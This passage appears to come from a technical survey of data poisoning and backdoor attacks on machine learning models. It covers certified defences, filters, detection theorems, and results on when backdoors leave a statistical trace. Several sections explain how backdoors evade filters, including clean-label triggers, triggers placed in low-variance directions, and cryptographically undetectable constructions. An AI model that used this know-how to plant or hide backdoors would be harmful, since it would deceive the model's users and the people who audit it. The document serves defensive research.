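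Training stops where the average gradient is close to zero. Bad examples can move that point only by shifting the average gradient, and a group that shifts an average also adds variance. Suppose the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, for every choice of parameters. Then, once the filter stops, the average gradient of the clean distribution is also close to zero, with an error of order σ√ε that doesn't grow with the number of parameters. This result holds with probability 9/10 and applies to neural networks, but it doesn't cover which examples the algorithm removed.

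In a spam classification test with 1% of the data corrupted, Sever had an error of about 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other methods and 3% without corruption. The attacks were designed to make the classifier worse on ordinary emails.

A backdoored network, by contrast, does well on clean data. It might classify every clean image correctly but label any truck carrying the trigger as a deer. Its average gradient on clean data can be zero, so Sever could return this network and still satisfy its guarantee. The filter may also have nothing to detect, because gradients on the poisoned examples are small once the network has fitted them. Tran and colleagues found that methods of this type didn't reliably detect backdoor examples.

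Prasad, Suggala and colleagues independently proposed a related method that robustly estimates the average gradient at each training step. It has the same limitation if the only goal is a low loss on clean data. Later work, such as *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), certifies robustness to backdoors specifically.

The guarantee is stronger when the average clean loss curves upward by at least κ in every direction, and so has a single minimum. The parameters that Sever returns then lie within a distance of order σ√ε/κ of the best clean parameters, apart from optimisation error. For a linear model, the output on any input, with or without a trigger, differs from that of the best clean model by at most this distance times the length of the input. A large trigger can still change the answer, because this bound grows with the length of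 the input.

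## How sphere and slab filters bound the damage to linear models

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) derives a bound for two simple filters on the harm that surviving poison can do to a linear classifier. Computing the bound does not require identifying the poisoned points.

The attacker here wants to raise the error rate on ordinary test data, for example to make a spam filter useless, rather than plant a backdoor. The attacker sees the clean training set, knows the defence, and can add poisoned points but not change existing ones. Let r be the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. Steinhardt and colleagues call this ratio ε, so their "30% poison" is 23% of all the points.

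### The two filters

Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1 and centroids μ₊ and μ₋. The sphere filter keeps a point if it lies close enough to the centroid of its own class:

$$\|x-\mu_y\|\le R_y.$$

The slab filter looks only at the point's position along the line between the centroids:

$$\big|(x-\mu_y)\cdot(\mu_y-\mu_{-y})\big|\le s_y.$$

The sketch shows the region where positive-class points pass both filters. The circle is the sphere, the two vertical lines are the edges of the slab, P is the positive class's centroid, and N is the negative class's centroid.

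```
                      |           |
                 .----|-----------|----.
               /      |  allowed  |      \
    N - - - - | - - - | - - P - - | - - - | - -
               \      |  region   |      /
                 '----|-----------|----'
                      |           |
```

The slab limits how far points can lie along the direction that best separates the centroids, and the sphere limits how far they can lie in all other directions, though only loosely when there are many of them.

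### Deriving the bound

The classifier predicts the sign of θ · x, and training minimises the hinge loss

$$\ell(\theta;x,y)=\max(0,\;1-y\,\theta\cdot x).$$

This loss is at least 1 for every misclassified point and never negative, so the average hinge loss is an upper limit on the error rate. Write L(θ) for the average loss on the clean training points, F for the region that passes both filters, and θ̂ for the model trained on the filtered data. The argument has four steps:

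1. Replace the test loss of θ̂ by its clean training loss L(θ̂). The two are close if the dataset is large and the defender limits the length of θ.
2. Add the loss of θ̂ on the surviving poison. Since no loss is negative, the total is at least L(θ̂).
3. Assume that the clean points lost to the filter hardly affect the model. Then θ̂ nearly minimises this total, so the total is no larger than it would be for any other θ.
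4. For a fixed θ, the attacker does best by putting every poisoned point at the place in F where the loss is highest.

Together these give

$$\text{test loss}\;\lesssim\;\min_\theta\Big[L(\theta)+r\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\Big].$$

Steps 3 and 4 amount to swapping a maximum and a minimum. The attacker actually moves first, and the defender then fits θ to the poisoned data. The bound assumes the defender chooses θ first, which can only help the attacker. Any θ gives a valid bound, so if one model has a low loss on the clean data and on every allowed point, no attack can do much damage.

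The result is approximate because of steps 1 and 3. Step 3 is a substantial assumption, since Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate the filters with thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, which would discard roughly 30% of it. The argument also needs a convex loss. With a neural network, an attacker could steer training into a bad local minimum, and step 3 would fail.

### A small example

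Take a single feature x. Of the positive points, 90% are at x = 2 and 10% are at x = 0.5, and the negative points mirror them. The positive centroid is 1.85. If the sphere has radius 2.85, the attacker can place a point labelled positive as far over as x = −1, where its loss is 1 + θ. With r = 0.3, three choices of θ give these bounds:

| θ | Clean loss | 0.3 × worst allowed loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
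| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The best bound is 0.525, at θ = 0.5. An attacker who puts all the poison at x = −1 makes the total loss exactly 0.525. But 0.45 of that is loss on the poison, and the model still classifies every clean point correctly. As a bound on the clean loss, it is loose whenever the trained model does not fit the poison.

If the radius shrinks to 1.6, every clean point still passes, but the worst allowed positive point is at x = 0.25, on the correct side of zero. A model with θ = 4 has no loss on any allowed point, so the bound drops to zero.

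### Computing the bound and a matching attack

Steinhardt and colleagues compute the minimum with an online learning algorithm, which updates a model a little after each new point. Starting from θ = 0, each round does the following:

1. Find the point in F with the highest loss under the current θ. For the hinge loss this is one quadratic program per label.
2. Record the bound that the current θ gives.
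3. Change θ slightly to reduce the clean loss plus r times the loss at that point.

The algorithm runs for as many rounds as there are poisoned points, about 3,900 for 13,007 clean images and r = 0.3. The smallest recorded value is the certificate, an upper limit on the worst-case total loss. The points the algorithm finds form an attack, and training on them gives a lower limit. The gap between the two limits is at most the algorithm's average regret, which is its average loss per round minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

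### Results with the true centroids

In the first experiments, the defender knows the centroids of the clean classes. The datasets were MNIST-1-7, which consists of handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish, which has 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from a pretrained network. With r = 0.3, the certified upper bounds on the error rate were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. The worst attack that Steinhardt and colleagues found raised the error to no more than 4% on either dataset. The model fitted the poison almost perfectly in these tests, so the bounds were much tighter than in the small example.

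Text was far easier to attack. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews with 89,527 distinct words, an attack with r = 0.03 raised the error from 12% to 23%. Most words are weak evidence of whether a review is favourable, so they enlarge the allowed region without moving the classes apart. Certificates for text were also looser, because the bound allows fractional word counts, which real documents can't have.

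### When the poison moves the centroids

A real defender has to compute the centroids from the poisoned data. In that setting, the attack with r = 0.3 raised the error to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish. Both datasets stayed safe with r up to 0.05, according to an approximate certificate that relies partly on random search.

A short calculation shows why the amount of poison matters so much. Let a fraction ε of one class sit at distance D from its clean centroid. The poison drags the centroid a distance εD towards itself, so it is only (1 − ε)D from the new centroid. It passes the sphere filter as long as

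$$D\le\frac{R}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If the two classes are the same size and all the poison goes into one of them, r = 0.3 gives ε = 37.5%, and the poison can lie 1.6R away. With r = 0.05, ε is 9.1% and the limit is only 1.1R. The slab can fail worse, because moving a centroid also turns the line between the centroids. On MNIST-1-7, Steinhardt and colleagues found that this rotation let the attacker place points well outside the original region.

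Estimating the centroids robustly limits how far the poison can move them. With 784 whitened features, a typical clean point lies 28 units from its centroid. If R is also 28 and ε = 9.1%, the poison can move the ordinary mean by 2.8 units, while a robust estimate would be off by only about √ε = 0.3 units, ignoring constants and sampling error. The certificate could allow for this error by using a larger radius. If the estimated centroid is within η of the true one, every point that passes the sphere filter lies within R + η of the true centroid, so the defender can compute the bound with R + η. The slab filter would need a similar allowance for error in its direction.

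Robust estimation is less promising for the 40% result. If all the poison is in one class, 37.5% of that class is poisoned, which is above the one-third limit for the reweighting methods described earlier.

Computing the certificate also requires clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing defences on known datasets, not for guaranteeing the safety of a deployed model.

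### What whitening would change

The sphere filter has the same weakness as unwhitened distance in the cigar-shaped cloud, where the standard deviation is 10 along the length and 1 across. A sphere that keeps 95% of the clean points has a radius of about 19.6, so it admits poison up to 19.6 standard deviations to the side. A sphere drawn after whitening that also keeps 95% has a radius of 2.45. In the original units, it is an ellipse that extends 24.5 units from the center along the cigar and 2.45 to the side.

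In the certificate, this changes the lowest value of yθ · x that an attacker can reach with the sphere filter alone:

$$y\,\theta\cdot\mu_y-R\|\theta\|\quad\text{becomes}\quad y\,\theta\cdot\mu_y-R\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}.$$

The second expression favours classifiers that rely on directions in which clean data varies little.

Whitening also makes the slab filter measure distance along the direction that Fisher's linear discriminant finds. If two cigar-shaped clouds have centroids 20 units apart lengthwise and 8 units apart crosswise, the filter then measures distance almost straight across the cigars. Steinhardt and colleagues mention using the covariance of the clean data as a possible extension but don't test it. A defender would have to estimate that covariance robustly, and errors in the estimate would also loosen the bound.

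### Which datasets resist poisoning

Later attacks, described in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), got past sphere, slab and three other filters. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

Filtering can also make a model easier to poison. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) estimates how many changes to the training data it takes to flip a chosen prediction. A nearest-neighbour filter raised the average estimate for only two of 15 datasets and lowered it for the rest.

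The slab worked better when the model updates after every new example. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) assumes filters fitted to clean data. If the allowed region for either class surrounds the origin, it contains points in every direction, and the attacker can push θ wherever they like with few examples. The slab often excluded the origin even when it kept 70% to 80% of the clean data, and it was the strongest filter in the paper's tests.

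Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, asked why some datasets resist attack without any filter. They first solved a case with one feature, two Gaussian classes of equal variance and a weight restricted to +1 or −1. The best attack places points only at the two ends of the allowed range, each with the wrong label. If the poison is strong enough to flip the sign of the weight, an error rate of 2% becomes 98%. Otherwise the attacker can only shift the threshold. Flipping the sign is harder when the classes are far apart relative to their spread and the allowed range is narrow.

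For general data, they give a simpler certificate that uses the clean model instead of the best θ, and the width of the allowed region instead of the exact worst point. In the small example with radius 2.85, this bound is 5.9 instead of 0.525, which is too large to limit the error rate. The quantities in it do track vulnerability, though. The table gives results for a linear classifier with hinge loss at r = 0.03. Suya and colleagues measured separation, spread and width along the clean model's weight vector, excluding test points the clean model misclassified.

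| Dataset | Error before | Increase, in points | Separation ÷ standard deviation | Separation ÷ allowed width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

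A low initial error does not protect a model from poisoning. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails nearest the decision boundary, the initial error fell to 0.2%, but the attack still raised it by 33 percentage points. On the full dataset, sphere and slab filters only reduced the error under attack from 34.8% to 28.8%.

Better features helped more. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from networks of increasing quality. Error increased less when either of the two ratios was higher, with a correlation of −0.98 for each. However, those networks had been trained on clean data, which a defender facing a backdoor can't assume they have.

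### More recent certificates

A bound on average test loss doesn't rule out a backdoor, and neither does the guarantee for Sever. Newer methods address this by certifying individual predictions or by computing the worst case for a chosen goal.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) finds the exact worst case by writing the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. For a linear classifier trained on 100 synthetic points, the solver could prove the optimum within an hour for at most five flipped labels. The guarantee also assumes that the starting point and the order of the data are fixed. A faster family of methods, which includes *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), tracks a range of possible values for each parameter during training, but methods of this family certified an accuracy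 of 0% on the tiny datasets that Sosnin and colleagues used.

Another approach trains many models and takes a majority vote of their predictions. If each training example goes to only one of N models, changing R examples can change at most R votes. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines this scheme with random noise on the test input, so the certificate also covers a small trigger. Certifying against the 250 poisoned trucks would take more than 500 models even if the vote were unanimous, leaving each model fewer than 100 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends poisoning certificates to language models, including certificates for the validity of an agent's tool calls when 0.5% of the data is poisoned.

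In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, each model trains on a small random sample of the data, with noise added to the training images and the test image. The certificate bounds how far an attacker can shift the distribution of these noisy inputs, and therefore the models' votes.

Suppose each model trains on 50 examples, 2% of the training set is poisoned, and the noise has standard deviation 1. About 36% of the models then train on no poisoned examples. If the attacker can change each poisoned image and the test image by a distance of at most 0.5, the simplest form of the certificate limits the change in any class's share of the vote to 27 percentage points. A class that wins by 80% to 20% therefore still wins under attack.

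In a test on MNIST-1-7 with correctly labelled poison, the method certified correct predictions for more than 45% of test images when 2% of the training set was poisoned. An earlier method that adds noise without sampling could not certify any predictions when more than 0.5% was poisoned. The attacker could change each image by a distance of 1, which is enough to turn one black pixel white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Adding a white patch of nine pixels to a black background would require a distance of 3. The MNIST experiments required training 10,000 models.

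## Whether a working backdoor must leave a statistical trace

A filter can only remove poison that differs measurably from clean data. If every working backdoor had to create such a difference, a good enough filter could in principle stop them all. A working backdoor must create some difference, but it doesn't have to be the one that filters measure.

### The argument for a trace

Qi and colleagues give two reasons why poisoned and clean images tend to separate in a network's features. First, to make the network classify a truck as a deer, the trigger has to outweigh every sign of a truck in the picture, so the network learns a very strong signal for the trigger that only poisoned images carry. Second, the network may learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to what deer look like, in which case nothing in training pushes poisoned and clean images towards similar features.

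Their measurements fit this account. They used the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. Six standard attacks on CIFAR-10 scored between 0.26 and 0.47.

A short calculation shows that some difference is unavoidable. Let A be the set of images that the backdoored network misclassifies. In the truck attack with 250 poisoned images, about 8% of clean test images fall in A, and so do at least 89% of trucks with the trigger. The two kinds of image therefore differ by at least 0.81 in total variation distance. In general,

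$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{clean},\text{triggered}) \ge \text{attack success rate} - \text{clean error rate}.$$

Only someone who knows the true labels can check whether an image is in A. The bound also concerns triggered test images. In a clean-label attack the network may classify the poisoned training images correctly, so the bound implies nothing about them.

### Why the target class can look normal

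The last layer of a network usually computes a score w · h for each class from the feature vector h and picks the class with the highest score. A successful trigger must make a truck's deer score exceed its truck score. That separates triggered trucks from clean trucks, but a filter compares the poison with clean deer, whose deer scores also exceed their truck scores.

Suppose a single feature has mean 3 for deer and −3 for trucks, with standard deviation 1 in both classes, and the network classifies an image as a deer when the feature is above zero. A trigger that adds 12 to the feature moves the truck mean to 9, six standard deviations above the deer mean. Adding only 6 still gets 99.9% of trucks classified as deer, but the poisoned trucks then have the same mean and covariance as the clean deer, so even perfect whitening would not distinguish them.

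*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) proves a similar limited guarantee for language models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words. If an attack sometimes succeeds and the model sometimes answers clean inputs correctly, the difference between two of the output layer's weight vectors separates at least one triggered input from one clean input. The clean input in that pair need not have the answer the attacker wants. In the experiments, a linear classifier perfectly separated triggered inputs from clean ones, far more than the proof guarantees.

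According to Qi and colleagues, attackers who control training have already made poisoned and clean features indistinguishable. They left open whether an attacker who only poisons data can do the same. In their 2022 test, SPECTRE removed less than 7% of the poison from attacks designed to reduce separation, and the attacks still worked. However, an observer who knew which images were poisoned could still see some difference.

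These attacks became much easier to detect when the number of poisoned images rose from 150 to 1,000, because the network then learned a strong signal for the trigger anyway. But using little poison isn't enough to hide a standard attack. SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poison from one that used only 50 poisoned images.

A defender with more information may be able to detect a trace that SPECTRE misses. With 30 trusted images per class, Yang and colleagues found at least 98.6% of the poison from one of these evasive attacks on each of three datasets.

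### Triggers that are natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that detecting backdoored training data is an ill-defined task unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on the modified dataset tended to classify other images as cats when they contained a hat.

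The same dataset could arise because photographers happened to take pictures of cats in hats or because an attacker added the hats. However much data or computing time it has, a detection algorithm that sees only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so it either flags innocent pictures in the first case or misses the attack in the second.

An attacker may not need to change the training data, because an ordinary classifier can have triggers that nobody planted but that behave like backdoors. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers to an image can make a CIFAR-10 network label it "deer".

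Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumption that each uses to escape the problem.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have separate features | The attacker reduces the separation |
| The trigger has a known kind of shape or size | The trigger is large but looks natural, like a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean data | Clean-label examples may improve it |
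| Common features are enough for good accuracy, and the attacker can't alter that many examples | Many useful features are rare |

The argument is strongest for clean-label attacks, where the labels are correct. If a truck is labeled "deer", a person can see the mistake without knowing anything about triggers. Trusted images and records of who supplied each picture can also help distinguish a planted feature from a natural one, because they add information that the dataset lacks. A defender who doesn't want the model to predict "cat" whenever it detects a hat has a reason to act whether or not an attacker added the hats.

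### A no-free-lunch theorem

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, turn the question into a statistical test. A fair coin decides whether n training examples come from the clean distribution P₀ or from the mixture (1 − ε)P₀ + εP_b, where P_b is the poison distribution. The detector has to say which. They consider four detectors, each better informed than the one before:

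1. One has the trained network and some extra clean examples.
2. One has the training data and some extra clean examples.
3. One has the training data and knows P₀ exactly.
4. One has the training data and knows both P₀ and P_b.

To rule out trivial cases, they require P₀ and P_b to be at least 1 − β apart in total variation distance. With β = 0.001, the two distributions hardly overlap.

The theorem states that if there are infinitely many possible examples, then for any detector of the third type there is a pair of distributions on which it does no better than guessing. The same holds for the first two types, since they have less information.

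The proof uses the birthday problem. Let P₀ be uniform over a huge number K of possible examples. The attacker secretly draws a list of L of them, with L at most βK, and takes all the poison from that list. The list is such a small part of the whole that the two distributions are almost as far apart as possible. But the detector doesn't know the list, so it can notice something only if an entry turns up twice. Averaged over possible lists, a sample without repeats looks exactly like clean data. The worst-case error is therefore at least

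$$\frac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{n^2}{L-n}\right).$$

With 50,000 training examples and a list of 10¹² entries, that is 49.87%, compared with 50% for guessing. To reduce the error to 10% at β = 0.001, a universal detector for CIFAR-10-sized images would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples.

The theorem doesn't require the poisoned examples to change how the trained network behaves. In the proof, the "poisoned" examples are ordinary examples with ordinary labels, and a network trained on them behaves, on average over the lists, like one trained on clean data. The proof therefore rules out a detector that catches every change in the data distribution, but it doesn't construct a working backdoor that leaves no statistical trace.

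Pichler and colleagues give a small example of a working attack on a detector that examines one known projection of the data. The attacker replaced half of 150 points, keeping their distribution along that projection the same, and moved the classifier's decision boundary. A standard test on the projection gave a p-value of 0.24, so it did not detect the attack. A detector that examined other projections might have caught it.

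Their positive result covers data with few possible values. If there are K of them, the detector can compare how often each value occurs with how often it should, and its error is at most

$$2K\exp\!\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2(1-\beta)^2}{K^2}\right).$$

At ε = 0.05 and β = 0.001, about 106,000 examples are enough to bring this below 10% for ten possible values, and about 15 million are enough for a hundred. Structure can also substitute for a small K. If telling unfamiliar data from clean data is learnable for the given family of distributions, then collecting more clean examples can bring the second detector as close as desired to the fourth. A filter that assumes roughly Gaussian clean features and distant poison relies on this kind of structure.

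Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. They prove that a clean dataset and an effectively poisoned one cannot be independent draws from the same distribution of datasets, and that a polynomial-time test can detect this, even when the attacker has unlimited computing power.

The two results are compatible. Esfandiari and colleagues consider only poisoning that has an effect, and their defender monitors a data source that was once clean. They also guarantee only that detection beats guessing, which an accuracy of 50.1% would satisfy. For filtering, knowing that someone has tampered with a dataset is less useful than knowing which examples to remove.

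### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable to any efficient algorithm. The attacker in the paper is a company that trains a model for a client, such as a loan classifier for a bank.

One construction adds a digital signature check to a trained model. When a slightly altered input carries a valid signature, the model returns whatever answer the attacker wants. Someone without the signing key who can only query the model cannot feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

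The other construction, for classifiers fitted on randomly chosen features, hides the backdoor even from a client who can inspect the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the client's unaltered data but secretly chooses the numbers that should be random. Distinguishing them from truly random numbers would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

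A poison filter finds nothing here because the data contains no poison. Where filters apply, the defender trains the model and draws the random numbers, so the attacker can use neither construction. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, and they cite the spectral-signature filter as the reason.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) also lets the attacker edit the model directly. The defender receives the model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the original and altered models could swap roles and no defender could tell them apart, much as with the natural and pasted hats. To prevent this, the paper draws the trigger at random after the attacker has chosen the original model.

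A defender with unlimited computing power can then almost always succeed if the share of inputs on which the two models differ is much smaller than 1/V. Here V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of the given type can label in every possible way. The defender makes several predictions of the input's label, each from a small random sample of the model's behaviour, and compares the majority vote with the model's answer. The defence fails for general programs of polynomial size if the defender's computing power is limited and certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

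### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Since some assumption is necessary, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one tied to the attack's success. They call any yes-or-no property of an input a feature, such as "has cat ears" or "contains the trigger". Let g(k) be the network's average output on examples with a feature after training on k other examples that have it, where a higher output means more confidence in the example's label. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example,

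$$s(k) = g(k+1)-g(k).$$

They assume that, at one chosen value of k, the trigger is stronger by a margin δ than any other feature with the same number of examples.

Their justification is that g(0) must be low, or the network would respond to the trigger without any poison, and g(p) must be high if p poisoned examples create a working backdoor, so g must rise somewhere between 0 and p. But this implies an average strength of only (g(p) − g(0))/p, which shrinks as the attacker adds poison. The rise may also happen away from the chosen k, and a natural feature may rise faster.

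One of their eight experiments failed for this reason. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, networks trained on random halves of the data had already learned the trigger fully, so one more poisoned image made no difference and the measured strength was about zero. The strength estimates separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of only 61%. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUC to 99%. More poison can therefore make each example's influence harder to measure, even while making the poisoned group easier to see in the features.

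To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, they train many networks on random subsets and fit a linear model that predicts each output from which examples were in the subset. They then look for the p examples that most improve the network's output on one another. If the linear model's mean squared error is at most η, the exact solution is the set of poisoned examples whenever

$$\delta > 2pC\sqrt{\eta}\,n^{1/4},$$

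where n is the size of the training set and C is a constant. For 750 poisoned images among 50,000 and C = 1, δ must exceed about 22,400√η, so the linear model has to be extremely accurate. The guarantee also requires knowing p and solving an NP-hard problem. In practice they try several values of p and use a greedy search, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The method nevertheless worked well in all eight experiments. After the highest-scoring images were removed and the network was retrained, accuracy on triggered images was within one percentage point of accuracy on clean ones. With SPECTRE, the gap was at least six points in every setting where it was tested. The method reduced clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points and required training 100,000 networks per experiment.

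If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the method removes examples of that feature instead. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would be a more effective trigger. That is a reasonable reply if the goal is to find the model's weaknesses, but the attacker's backdoor would remain and the training set would lose a group of natural examples, such as deer with antlers.

### Room for a second rule

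Manoj and Blum study when a learner can fit both the clean data and the backdoor. They define memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a classifier of a given type can label arbitrarily while agreeing with the true labels on clean data with probability 1. A successful attack exists if this capacity, counting only sets that an allowed trigger can produce, is at least one. If it is zero, no attack meets their criteria.

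Linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin have zero capacity when clean data fills a convex region around the origin, because any tilt of the boundary mislabels some clean points. A classifier trained on poisoned data must therefore either fail to fit the poison or make errors on clean data, and the defender could notice either trace.

Neural networks usually have plenty of spare capacity, so the absence of training errors doesn't rule out a backdoor. The poison can still be detectable, however. When the trigger lies in a direction where clean data has zero variance, as in Manoj and Blum's result for linear classifiers, the Mahalanobis separation ρ is infinite. Such a direction makes the attack easiest, but it also makes the poison easiest to find, provided the defender keeps that direction when projecting the features.

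They also show that poison can leave a trace in the robust loss, which counts errors under any trigger from a known set. With enough data, minimising this loss either produces a classifier that resists the backdoor or fails to bring the loss down, which indicates that the data is corrupted. In their test on handwritten digits, the loss rose with the share of poisoned examples.

### Weaker triggers and fainter traces

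Recent theory relates the strength of a trigger to the amount of poison it needs. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) study two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. The attacker shifts a small fraction π of one class by a fixed trigger and gives those points the other class's label. Let a be the trigger's length after whitening by the clean covariance. The trigger is chosen to be perpendicular to the difference between the class means after whitening, so that a clean classifier doesn't respond to it.

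A backdoor in a linear classifier achieves a given success rate only if πa² reaches a fixed value. That product is also roughly the variance that the trigger adds to the target class, so a working backdoor in this setting must leave a trace of fixed size. For a classifier with 97.7% clean accuracy, the formula gives πa² ≈ 5.4 for a 90% success rate at low poison rates. The clean variance is 1, so the poison would be obvious with enough data.

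Neural networks can also learn new features. Seddik and Seddik model this with a single neuron that squares its input and aligns with the trigger, so that πa⁴ is now the quantity that must reach a fixed value. If the attacker uses a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the linear classifier but only 3.2 times as strong for the squaring neuron. For the squaring neuron, the variance added by the trigger therefore falls to a tenth. In both cases the loss of clean accuracy is only of order π², so accuracy gives little warning.

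The same ordering held in real networks. At every poison rate, networks that learned features could be backdoored with a weaker trigger than networks with frozen features, on artificial data, two sets of small greyscale images, and CIFAR-10.

*RPP* guarantees detection of triggers above a certain size and reports that smaller ones rarely succeed at the usual amounts of poison. The result for learned features suggests that whether the second claim holds depends on the network and the amount of poison.

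An attacker who wants to keep the visible change small gets the most effect in the directions where clean data varies least, because whitening stretches those directions. Seddik and Seddik describe this backwards in their text, but their formula is clear. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites an earlier hypothesis that also favours low-variance directions. Robust whitening also helps the defender most in these directions.

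Rarer poison also has to lie farther out. Under the law for learned features, a² grows as 1/√π, faster than the log(1/ε) that robust whitening requires, so in this model a defender with unlimited data could detect the poison once it was rare enough. With 5,000 images, the outcome depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose a shift of 5 is just enough at a poison rate of 5%, where it adds about 1.2 to the variance. At 0.05%, which is two or three images, the shift must be 15.8 and adds only about 0.12, roughly the sampling error in 20 dimensions. The poisoned images are then hard to detect as a group, but each is still an obvious outlier because a typical clean point in 20 dimensions is only 4.5 units from the centre. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical clean point is 64 units from the centre and a poisoned one only about 66.
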